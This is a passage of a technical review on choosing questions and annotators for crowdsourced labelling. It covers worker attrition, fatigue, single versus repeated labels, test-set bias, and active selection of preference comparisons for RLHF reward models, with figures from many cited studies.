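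The 117.8% improvement is measured against a rule that asks the most uncertain question. That rule favours the hardest questions, which is a poor strategy for volunteers who leave when they get things wrong. It may do worse than round-robin assignment, which would have mixed easy questions with hard ones at no extra effort. Kobren and colleagues did not compare their own rule with round-robin assignment.

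Kobren and colleagues also did not check the inferred labels against the truth to see how much more accurate they had become. Information gain is an estimate, and its reliability depends on the accuracy figures used to calculate it. If a program estimates that a user is right 90% of the time, it counts each answer to a yes/no question as 0.53 bits. If that user is right only 60% of the time on the questions that matter, each answer is really worth 0.03 bits. A requester cannot work out from the gain in bits how many labels the method would correct or how many answers it would save.

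### Goals and the length of the quiz

Kobren and colleagues got a larger effect without an assignment rule, by no longer telling users how long the quiz was. This raised the information collected by 134% to 148%. A visible last question gives people an obvious place to stop, and without one, many carried on.

They then added goals, such as earning a badge. A goal gives users a reason to continue, but they often leave once they reach it. A fixed goal can therefore shorten the visits of people who would otherwise have continued past it, and badly timed goals did reduce participation. When the program timed goals to suit each user and also chose the questions, it collected up to 249% more information than with a fixed objective.

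Most of that gain came from hiding the length, which increased the information collected by 148%, to 2.48 times the original amount. With well-timed goals as well, the increase was 249%, or 3.49 times the original amount. If both figures share the same starting point, the goals added about 41% to what hiding the length had already achieved.

Leaderboards on Quizz had a similar problem. They strongly encouraged participation when the site was new and users could reach the top positions with little effort, but began to discourage it as the best scores rose. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich tried ranking users on the past week alone, which put the top positions within reach again, and participation recovered.

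### Why paid workers leave

Paid workers have a reason to stay even when they are doing badly, because they still earn money. Weak volunteers had dropped out of Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich's quizzes, but when the researchers hired people by the question or by the hour, the weaker ones stayed and kept submitting poor answers.

Many paid workers do leave, though, often before they have done anything. Han, Roitero and colleagues (2019), in *All Those Wasted Hours*, tracked workers on Figure Eight (formerly CrowdFlower) who were asked to judge how relevant eight documents were to a search topic. Workers completed 7,067 HITs and abandoned 11,563. In 67% of the abandoned HITs, they left before judging the first document. Only about 15% of departures came after the first judgment but before the eighth, when a better choice of next question might have kept the worker going.

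Another 19% left after judging all eight documents at least once, typically because they had failed the quality checks. These workers had done a full HIT's work without being paid. Across the experiment, people spent 616 hours on HITs they never finished.

Han and colleagues then changed one condition at a time in a shorter version of the task:

| Version of the HIT | Abandonment |
|---|---|
| Six documents for 30 cents, no quality checks | 47.4% |
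| Six documents for 10 cents | 51.7% |
| Three documents for 15 cents | 52.2% |
| Six documents for 30 cents, with quality checks | 91.5% |

Cutting the pay by two-thirds increased abandonment by about four percentage points, and halving the length did not reduce it. The quality checks had by far the largest effect. Gold questions can therefore affect who finishes the job, as well as adding to what a requester pays for answers.

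Losing those workers does not always harm the labels. Workers who finished had an agreement score of 0.74 with experts, compared with 0.33 for workers who left, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from guessing. A program that tried to keep everyone would therefore collect more of the weaker answers. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) saw a similar pattern among paid workers. When the researchers set a high standard for accepting work, people who fell below it tended to leave, while those who met it continued at their usual quality.

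Difficulty matters to paid workers too. In the 2016 study *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, workers looked for faults in computer code. Of the 106 people who gave reasons for quitting, 69 said the task was too difficult, 11 said it was too long and 7 said it was boring. An assignment rule can reduce the problem of difficulty by giving each worker questions they are able to answer.

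Long or demanding tasks still lose most of their workers. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021) asked people to judge political statements on several scales, and 52% of its 681 workers abandoned the task while 29% completed it. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) used a more demanding version, with two extra questionnaires and another scale. Of its 2,742 workers, 75% abandoned the task and 11% completed it. Most of those who left stopped after the first statement.

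Hiding a task's length worked well with volunteers but would probably backfire with paid workers, who use the length to judge whether the task is worth their time. In Han and colleagues' survey of Mechanical Turk workers, nearly 65% said that completion time strongly influenced their decision to abandon a task. If a HIT pays only on completion, hiding its length would also prevent workers from knowing how much they had to do before they earned anything.

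### When annotators stay but tire

A survival model only predicts whether a worker will answer, but a tired worker may keep answering with less care. QASCA and Quizz treat a worker's accuracy as fixed, so their estimates would be slow to reflect any decline.

The largest body of evidence suggests that this is usually a safe assumption. Hata and colleagues examined about nine million answers and descriptions from Mechanical Turk workers, collected over three to nine months. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them. On yes/no checks of other people's work, agreement with the majority rose from 88.1% to 89.0%. Workers' average quality on their first five tasks predicted their quality in the last tenth of their work with a mean error of 3.4 points.

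However, these workers chose to keep going and could stop whenever they felt tired. They also did most of the work, with the busiest 20% of workers completing roughly 90% of the tasks. Keeping them matters far more to a requester than keeping the average visitor.

Annotators with a fixed quota have less freedom to stop. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three paid students as they labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement between the students, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two students also began giving the same label many times in a row, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they had stopped considering each tweet.

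The time between the first and last student's label on a tweet predicted disagreement, but how fast the students worked did not. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on those where the gap was longer than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy and interpret borderline cases similarly. But the long gaps came mostly in the later batches, when the students also had tests and deadlines, so agreement may have fallen because they were busier and more tired. With only three annotators, the study cannot separate these explanations. It does show that an accuracy estimate from the first week may be out of date by the fifth week.

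For preference comparisons, there is little direct evidence either way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress or strain could shift which AI output a person prefers, and that people working under the same conditions might shift in the same direction. Collecting more answers would not remove such a shift, and would make the result look more certain. Suppose rested annotators prefer output A 60% of the time and tired ones only 45% of the time. Once more than two-thirds of the answers come from tired annotators, the majority prefers B.

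This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no new data to test it. They point out that preference datasets usually leave out how long each person had been working, when they took breaks and how heavy their workload was. A developer would need to record those details to find out whether tired annotators choose differently, or to train a program to offer them a break before tiredness affects their choices.

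## Repeating a question or asking a new one when the answers train a model

QASCA and CrowdDQS both try to get a correct label for every question in the requester's pool, but a requester buying training data wants a model that does well on cases nobody has labelled. A few wrong labels among thousands may do that model little harm, and the workers needed to correct them could answer new questions instead.

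### Three thousand answers, spent two ways

Suppose a requester can afford 3,000 answers to yes/no questions, from workers who are right 80% of the time. Asking 3,000 questions once each gives 3,000 labels, 80% of them correct. Asking 1,000 questions three times each and taking the majority vote gives 1,000 labels, 89.6% of them correct.

Which is better depends on how a model learns. It looks for features that go with one label more often than the other, such as a word that appears mostly in positive tweets. Wrong labels weaken that link. If a share *a* of the labels is correct, each wrong label cancels out a right one, which leaves the link at 2*a* − 1 of its true strength, or 60% when *a* is 80%. Chance differences between questions also blur the link, and the blur shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The link therefore stands out from the blur in proportion to (2*a*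 − 1) × √(number of questions). Squaring this gives a rough measure of what the labels are worth, in units of perfectly labelled questions:

usable signal = number of questions × (2 × accuracy − 1)²

- 3,000 questions asked once: 3,000 × 0.6² = 1,080
- 1,000 questions asked three times: 1,000 × 0.792² = 627

Asking a third worker only when the first two disagree partly closes the gap. It reaches the same 89.6% accuracy with an average of 2.32 answers per question, so 3,000 answers cover 1,293 questions and the signal is 811.

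Less accurate workers would not reverse the result. *Don’t Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that going from one answer to three multiplies 2*a* − 1 by 1 + 2*a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 1.5. Three answers therefore provide at most 2.25 times the signal of one but cost three times as much.

The comparison so far has assumed that new questions are free to prepare. In practice, someone may have to take a photograph or extract product details from two web pages before a worker can answer. If preparing a question costs as much as *c* answers, asking it once costs 1 + *c* and three times costs 3 + *c*. With 80% accuracy, the signal per unit of money is 0.36/(1 + *c*) for one answer and 0.627/(3 + *c*) for three, so three answers give more signal for the money when *c* is above about 1.7.

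| Worker accuracy | Preparation cost above which three answers win | The same, if two matching answers end the question |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.7 answers | 0.2 answers |
| 70% | 1.0 answers | 0.4 answers |
| 80% | 1.7 answers | 0.8 answers |
| 90% | 4.1 answers | 2.0 answers |

Zheng and colleagues paid half a cent per answer. At that price, 1.7 answers cost less than a cent, so repeating questions would be justified if preparing a new one took almost any manual work.

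The measure assumes two possible labels, mistakes that are independent and equally likely in either direction, and features that each give only a little information about the label. It also assumes that scattered mistakes cancel out because the model averages over its examples, which some models don't do.

### Models that learn the mistakes

In *Get Another Label?* (2008), Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis compared repeated and single labels on 12 datasets, flipping known labels at random to imitate workers' mistakes. They trained decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple tests. On a mushroom dataset, when the simulated workers were right 60% of the time, collecting more labels for the same 100 examples produced better trees than labelling new examples. When the workers were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples to relabel, labelling new examples produced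 better trees.

Repeating questions worked better at 60% accuracy, which contradicts the rough measure. By that measure, 5,000 single labels of 60% accuracy are equivalent to 200 perfect ones, while 100 examples are equivalent to at most 100 perfect labels, however many answers each receives.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, explain why trees might behave differently. In their example, a model learns from people's ages who counts as a senior citizen, and the correct cut-off is 65. A model limited to one cut-off will end up near 65 even if many labels are wrong, but one that can divide ages into any number of ranges may create a separate range for each mislabelled person. Decision trees can divide ages this way, so they can learn the mistakes along with the pattern.

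Their simulations support this. With 500 answers from workers who were right 75% of the time, logistic regression and support vector machines, which in effect draw one boundary between the labels, did best with single labels. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour models did better with repeated ones. Repeated labels lost their advantage for trees as the number of answers grew, because there were eventually enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. Single labels overtook repeated ones at about 60,000 answers when workers were 75% accurate, and at about 4,000 when they were 55% accurate.

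Repetition lost its advantage sooner with worse workers, where majority voting helps less. A majority vote of three raises accuracy from 55% to only 57.5%, but from 75% to 84.4%. Lin and colleagues also trained logistic regression on 12 real datasets with simulated workers. At 55% worker accuracy, repetition did better on five of them, all with 100 or more features. With more features, even a simple model has more ways to fit wrong labels.

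In experiments on handwritten digits with deliberately corrupted labels, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (*Quantity vs Quality*, 2022) also found that repeating labels mattered more as noise increased.

The cost of preparing examples mattered, as the formula predicts. When Sheng and colleagues made a new example cost three times as much as a label, again with labels that were 60% accurate, five labels per example beat one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

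### Judging workers whose questions never overlap

Another problem with collecting only one answer per question is that workers never disagree. Dawid and Skene's method relies on agreement to estimate each worker's accuracy, so it rates every worker as perfect.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, use the model being trained as the missing second opinion. Their method has four steps:

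1. Train a model on the raw labels.
2. Compare each worker's answers with the model's predictions, and estimate the worker's confusion matrix from the differences.
3. Use the matrices to calculate a posterior for every question.
4. Train the model again, counting each possible label in proportion to its posterior probability.

This works if the model learns the general pattern without memorising the wrong labels, and if each worker answers enough questions. A careful worker will then agree with the model more often than one who guesses.

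They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 100 simulated workers. Each worker had a 20% chance of being perfect and otherwise guessed, so on average 28% of answers were right. For a fixed total number of answers, their method did best with one answer per photograph. With Dawid and Skene's estimates, results improved as the number of answers per photograph rose from one to five. The better way to spend the budget therefore depended on how the requester planned to estimate workers' skill.

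Khetan and colleagues also proved that, for yes/no questions and a large enough budget, collecting one answer per question is best when workers are at least 82.5% accurate. That threshold comes from a bound on the model's error. In the experiments, one answer per question worked best even with much less accurate workers.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated mistakes, but one test used the original crowd answers for MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which workers had marked the objects they saw. With a limit of 35,000 answers, collecting one label per photograph again worked best. In a separate comparison that used all nine answers for each photograph, the new method reached an F-score of 0.451, compared with 0.433 for majority vote and 0.512 for training on the final, corrected labels. The new method therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap between majority vote and corrected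 labels.

### Letting a program choose between the two

Sheng and colleagues gave each training example three labels, then compared ways of choosing which examples to label again. Round-robin relabelling gave an average model accuracy of 73.65% across the 12 datasets. Choosing examples whose labels were uncertain gave 76.35%, and choosing those whose model predictions were uncertain gave 78.77%. Combining both kinds of uncertainty gave 79.46%.

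A simpler rule that chose the examples with the most evenly split votes eventually did worse than rotation at improving the labels. If workers are right 60% of the time, a split of 600 to 400 leaves almost no doubt about the correct label, but the rule still rates it as very uncertain. The rule also never returns to an example with three matching wrong answers.

These rules only chose among examples that already had labels. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, let the program choose between repeating a question and asking a new one. They built on active learning, in which a program picks the examples that should improve the model most. A standard rule picks the example that the model predicts with the least confidence. When questions can be repeated, this rule can get stuck on an example near the model's decision boundary. If another answer leaves the example's majority label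 unchanged, the model stays the same and the program picks that example again.

Their alternative, impact sampling, retrains the model with each possible answer to a candidate question and counts how many of its predictions change. It then selects the question whose answer could change the most predictions. If one more answer could not overturn a label, the method calculates the effect of overturning it and divides that by the number of answers needed to do so. This avoids the problem that Chen and colleagues found in rules based only on the next answer.

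In simulations with 75% accurate workers, impact sampling clearly beat active learning without repetition. With real crowd answers, it did significantly better at training a model to recognise sentences about where someone was born, but its advantage in classifying galaxies was not statistically significant. Impact sampling was also slow, taking more than seven hours to choose 1,000 questions about the sentences. That is about 26 seconds per question, which Lin and colleagues estimate is roughly as long as a person would take to answer one. The model was a logistic regression, which is quick to retrain, but retraining a large language model for every candidate question would be impractical.

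### Evidence from language models

Language models are flexible enough to memorise wrong labels, so the argument about decision trees should favour repeating questions. However, they have already learned a lot from other text before fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), so they may need fewer examples to find the pattern. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 paper by Chen, Yu and Bowman, *Clean or Annotate*, as evidence that fine-tuning under realistic noise works better with single labels on more examples.

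*REALM* (2026) applies an idea similar to Khetan and colleagues' to language models, estimating each annotator's reliability while fine-tuning the model. In tests with simulated annotators on five datasets, it gave near-random annotators a reliability of zero, and the estimate stayed there when training ran ten times longer. Their labels then had almost no effect on the model, so it did not memorise them. The risk of memorisation was greatest on a set of medical questions with only 450 training examples, where the standard training run went through the data about 28 times and models trained on the raw labels got worse as training continued. The method makes single labels safer to use, but these tests don't show that single labels are better value than repeated ones.

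*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compares ways of spending a fixed number of labels on models that search for relevant text. One version had one labelled relevant passage for every search query, while others had two, three or four for proportionally fewer queries. Ranking quality at the top of the results fell as the number of labelled passages per query rose. A language model supplied the extra labels, which identified further relevant passages instead of checking the first one. The result therefore supports covering more queries, but it provides little evidence about how often to repeat a question that people may get wrong.

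### Test sets

Wrong labels in a test set distort a model's score. Suppose a model answers 95% of yes/no questions correctly, and the test labels are 80% accurate. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%. A larger test set only measures that 77% more precisely. Using the majority of three workers' answers as each label raises the score to 85.6%, closer to the true 95%.

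A requester who knows the label accuracy *a* can also correct the score:

true accuracy = (score − (1 − *a*))/(2*a* − 1)

Here that gives (0.77 − 0.2)/0.6 = 95%. But the correction requires the model's mistakes to be independent of the workers'. If both tend to get the same questions wrong, they agree more often and the corrected score is too high.

Repetition is less useful when the requester only wants to know which of two models is better. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for yes/no questions and a large enough budget, collecting one answer per question gives the best chance of picking the better model. They also checked more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception at smaller budgets. For example, a requester might compare the 95% model with one that is right 90% of the time, assuming that the models' mistakes are independent. With 300 answers from workers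 who are 80% accurate, the requester would pick the wrong model about 8% of the time by asking 300 questions once each, and about 14% of the time by asking 100 questions three times each.

Their result does not hold if new questions are expensive, or if the label errors favour the worse model, which can happen when that model has trained on part of the test set. They also advise collecting several answers for a small sample first, to check whether the instructions are clear.

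Some tests measure whether a model reproduces the range of people's opinions, and one answer per question cannot show whether people agree or split 60–40. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, ran simulations based on five sets of human ratings, including judgments of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot conversations. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough to compare two models reliably on at least one measure. The smallest sufficient total almost always included more than ten ratings per item. Measures that compared the full spread of answers benefited most from extra ratings per item.

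### When the labelled questions no longer mirror the pool

An adaptive program that chooses which questions to label also changes the mix of questions in the training or test set. For example, it might select 100 easy and 100 hard questions from the earlier pool of 800 easy and 200 hard ones. A model that is right on 95% of the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones would score 89% on the whole pool but only 80% on the selected questions. If the requester instead discards questions on which workers never agree, the remaining set is too easy and the model's score is too high.

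Weighting can correct this. Each selected question counts in proportion to one divided by its chance of selection. An easy question had a 1 in 8 chance, so it gets a weight of 8, and a hard one had a 1 in 2 chance, so it gets a weight of 2. The weighted score is

(100 × 8 × 0.95 + 100 × 2 × 0.65)/1,000 = 89%.

In training, the same weights multiply each question's contribution to the error that training reduces. This correction can make the result less reliable, because a few heavily weighted questions can dominate it. These 200 weighted questions provide roughly as much information as 147 drawn at random.

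Weighting also requires every question to have a known chance of selection above zero. A program that always takes the highest-scoring questions never selects the rest, and weighting cannot make up for missing questions. Reserving part of the budget for random selection avoids this. For a test set, it is simpler to draw all the questions at random and use adaptive selection only for the training data.

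Developers sometimes want a skewed selection. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained language models on reasoning problems with GRPO, a method in which a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts. Training on the 10% of problems that the original model failed most often brought gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy ones, because a model that solves a problem on every attempt has no difference to learn from. Reweighting the sample towards easy problems would have removed much of the benefit. However, these problems were hard for the model, not necessarily for annotators. When a question is hard for annotators, its label is more likely to be wrong, so a program that selects such questions will fill the training set with the least reliable answers.

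## Choosing comparisons and annotators for preference data

Preference comparisons are often hard for annotators, because both outputs may be good or people may differ about which is better. There is no known correct answer to check the label against, and a developer can usually pay for only a tiny share of the possible comparisons.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. They then ask people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model on the choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

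Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores *r*_A and *r*_B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 1 gives 73%, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

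Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices more probable. Suppose the reward model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen over B. If the annotator picks A, training widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to the other 27%. If the annotator picks B, training narrows it in proportion to 73%. The two adjustments cancel out when people pick A 73% of the time, so the gap comes to reflect how often people choose each output. A 60–40 split corresponds to a gap of 0.41 and a 90–10 split to a gap of 2.2. Each adjustment also changes the scores of outputs with similar features, so the model can score outputs that nobody has compared.

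*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this approach to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, so the predicted probability of any choice could not exceed 95%.

They also found that people had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

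Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, using the same formula.

### Who makes the comparisons, and at what cost

There is no standard way to collect preference data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices a developer has to make, including how many annotators to use, what qualifications they need, how to check their work and how to combine their answers. Developers of current projects make these choices very differently, and in their technical reports they often explain their reasoning only partly or not at all.

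Costs vary just as widely. Christiano and colleagues' (2017) contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), lawyers judging legal work made 1,530 comparisons and scored outputs against a checklist 1,539 times. The project put the total cost at $48,500, valuing law-firm time at $1,000 an hour and the time of annotators recruited through the data company Snorkel AI at $125 an hour. That is about $16 per judgment, more than 2,000 times Christiano and colleagues' estimate. The lawyers' answers were for evaluation rather than training, but they show how expensive comparisons become when annotators need professional knowledge.

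Many developers of open models use AI judges instead. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, in which several language models respond to each prompt, an AI judge scores or ranks the responses, and a program selects a preferred one and a rejected one. Developers used data of this kind to train Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, they used no judge and instead paired a large model's response with a small model's, treating the large model's as better. An open model can therefore be trained on preference data that includes no human comparisons. These examples do not show how much of the preference data for commercial models still comes from people.

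An AI judge can match human choices fairly well even where people often disagree with each other. For *ReFigBench* (2026), annotators compared AI-made copies of scientific figures. When an annotator had a clear preference, the AI judge agreed 72.4% of the time. Two annotators who saw the same pair agreed 59.1% of the time, based on only 154 pairs. Annotators had no clear preference in 30% of their answers. When those answers are included, the AI judge's agreement falls to between 51% and 53%, so its apparent advantage over a second annotator may come partly from leaving them out.

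### What a program has to choose

A program that assigns preference comparisons has to choose a prompt, two outputs and an annotator, and decide whether to repeat a comparison or ask a new one. Melikidze and colleagues generated 30 responses per prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs for each prompt. With 60,000 prompts, that makes about 26 million comparisons.

QASCA scores an answer by its effect on the question asked. But a developer with 26 million possible comparisons will never ask about most of them, so an answer is useful mainly because it improves the reward model's predictions about the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats choosing comparisons and annotators as an experimental design problem, in which the developer tries to learn as much as possible about the reward model.

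A language model can write new pairs of responses cheaply, which is a reason to collect labels on new pairs rather than ask several people to label the same pair. But a developer needs some pairs labelled by more than one person to see how often people disagree.

### Missing evidence and real splits

A reward model may give two outputs equal chances of being preferred because it was trained on too few similar comparisons, or because it was trained on many in which people split evenly. More answers would resolve the uncertainty in the first case but only confirm the split in the second.

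One way to distinguish these cases is to train several reward models and compare their predictions. Suppose three models estimate the chance that people prefer A:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.35 bits |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so a rule that picks the comparison closest to 50% would treat them as equally useful. Expected information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. For the first pair, this is 1 − (0.47 + 1 + 0.47)/3 = 0.35 bits, and an answer would show which of the models is nearer the truth. For the second pair, all three models make the same prediction, so no answer could favour one over another.

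This only works if the models' predictions differ when they lack evidence. If all three learned the same mistake from the same data, they may make the same wrong prediction, and the program will not request a label for it.

Some answers also reflect no stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators may answer simply because the task requires it. If such answers are evenly divided, they look like real disagreement. Asking the same people again would help distinguish the two, because people with real preferences should mostly repeat their choices.

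### Asking where reward models disagree

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to choose which clips to show people. Their program works as follows:

1. It trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons so far.
2. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needs.
3. Each reward model predicts which clip a person would prefer.
4. The program sends people the pairs for which the predictions vary most.

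The researchers compared this rule with random selection, using 700 comparisons for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, the disagreement rule made performance worse. Annotators' mistakes cannot explain this, because in these tests a program answered and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and suggested that a better one would estimate the value of the information in each answer. Clips that cause disagreement may also be ones that a trained robot would rarely produce, so learning to score them would help little.

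Later tests on control tasks also gave mixed results. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing comparisons by disagreement helped a simulated robot with some tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference to others. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) used real answers from six people guiding an agent through a maze. Random selection did slightly better than disagreement when 15 comparisons were chosen from each person's 100, but disagreement did slightly better when the program could choose from all 600, perhaps because a larger pool contained more useful pairs.

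The benefit of active selection also depends on how the program estimates uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active and random selection using five ways of estimating it. Active selection was significantly better with three of them, including an ensemble of reward models. It did not help with dropout, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network, and it made no difference with the paper's own method. *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. Showing people longer stretches of behaviour in each comparison mattered much more.

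### Optimal design

Optimal design is a branch of statistics about choosing measurements to estimate unknown quantities as precisely as possible. When researchers apply it to preferences, they usually assume that an output's score is a weighted sum of its features. Comparing two outputs then gives information about the weights of the features on which they differ.

The most common version, D-optimal design, picks the comparison that most increases the determinant of a matrix recording the information so far. In a simple case with two separate features, the determinant is the product of the information about each. Suppose earlier comparisons have provided 9 units of information about the weight of accuracy and 1 unit about the weight of length, so the product is 9. One more unit about accuracy would raise the product to 10, while one more about length would raise it to 18. The program therefore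 asks people to compare outputs of different lengths.

The information from a comparison also depends on how predictable the answer is. It is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the person picks A. This product is 0.25 for an even split and 0.09 for a 90–10 split.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that this approach may keep reducing uncertainty that no longer matters. Suppose the score gap for one pair is between 1 and 5, and the gap for another is between −0.3 and 0.7. The first estimate is much less precise, but the program already knows which output is better. For the second pair, it does not. Their simpler rule therefore calculates

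remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated gap

and asks about the pair with the highest value. This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second, so the program asks about the second.

They show how much this can save in an artificial case with *d* unrelated comparisons, where one has a small gap *ε* and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that only reduces the margins of error needs a number of answers proportional to *d*/*ε*², because it spreads them almost evenly. Zhao and Jun's rule needs *d* + 1/*ε*². With 100 comparisons and a smallest gap of 0.1, those figures are 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

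The rule needs fewer answers for clear pairs but, like AskIt!, can need many for close ones. Zhao and Jun's guarantee assumes no exact ties. A developer may not need to know which of two almost equally popular outputs slightly more people prefer, since choosing the wrong one would make little difference to users.

### Dueling bandits

A dueling bandit is a version of the multi-armed bandit in which the program compares two options at a time instead of measuring the reward of one. For preference data, the options are different responses to the same prompt. The program keeps an estimated score and a margin of error for each response, chooses two to compare, and updates its estimates after the annotator answers.

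Double Thompson sampling is one way to choose which two responses to compare. The program draws a random score for each response from that response's plausible range and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again to pick the second. This concentrates comparisons on responses that might be the best.

Melikidze and colleagues thought that good training data needed pairs of responses that differ more in quality. Suppose responses A, B and C have estimated scores of 2, 1.8 and −1. Double Thompson sampling will usually compare A with B, but the annotator's choice may be close to random and shows a model little about what to avoid. Their method, double reverse Thompson sampling, draws a random set of plausible scores twice. It picks the response with the highest score in the first draw and the one with the lowest in the second, so it will usually compare A with C. Another of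 their methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest gap in scores that the margins of error allow.

They tested these rules by training the model Tulu 3 8B on one comparison for each of about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. An AI judge supplied the answers. The table gives the gain over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a model trained with DPO and for a separate reward model.

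| How the program chose the two responses | Average gain, trained model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB (another dueling bandit rule) | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

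Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 for the trained model and 0.02 for the reward model as noise. By that standard, all three existing bandit rules did worse than random selection for the trained model, and none did better for the reward model. The new rules beat random selection for both. Pairing a large model with a small one, which requires no selection or judging, worked best for DPO but produced by far the worst reward model.

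More than half of double reverse Thompson sampling's lead over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares responses. Its gains on mathematics and instruction-following were much smaller, at about 0.03 and 0.02.

With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better DPO results than 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 to match one trained on the full dataset collected without active selection, so the number of comparisons saved depends heavily on what the developer is training. These counts also leave out the cost of generating 30 responses to every prompt, which Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge was substantial.

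### When random selection is hard to beat

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection during training, drawing each new comparison from the model's latest responses. The active rule first picked the prompts where the model's responses had the highest entropy. From these, it chose the pairs with the largest gap between the scores implied by the model itself.

In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) used D-optimal design to choose the annotator as well as the comparison.

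| Test | Model trained | Data | Comparisons | Result against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun | Reward model on top of Gemma 2 2B | Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset | Batches of 50 | More accurate |
| Liu and colleagues | Reward model on top of Gemma 7B | PRISM, with ratings from identifiable annotators | 5,000 | More accurate |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Tulu 3 8B | UltraFeedback prompts, AI judge | About 60,000 | Better with large gaps, worse or no better with older bandit rules |
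| Oh and colleagues | Four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | Anthropic's dataset and UltraFeedback, AI judges | Drawn from 10,000 examples per setting | No consistent gain |

Oh and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from active selection in how often AI judges, standing in for people, preferred the trained model's responses. The result held with judges from the GPT-5 family. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round as random selection.

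Active selection did help in one setting, when Gemma 2B was trained to be harmless. Random selection lowered the model's scores on general ability tests by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, though results varied widely between runs and some runs collapsed. Active selection kept the losses below half a point, but did not produce responses that the judges liked better. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

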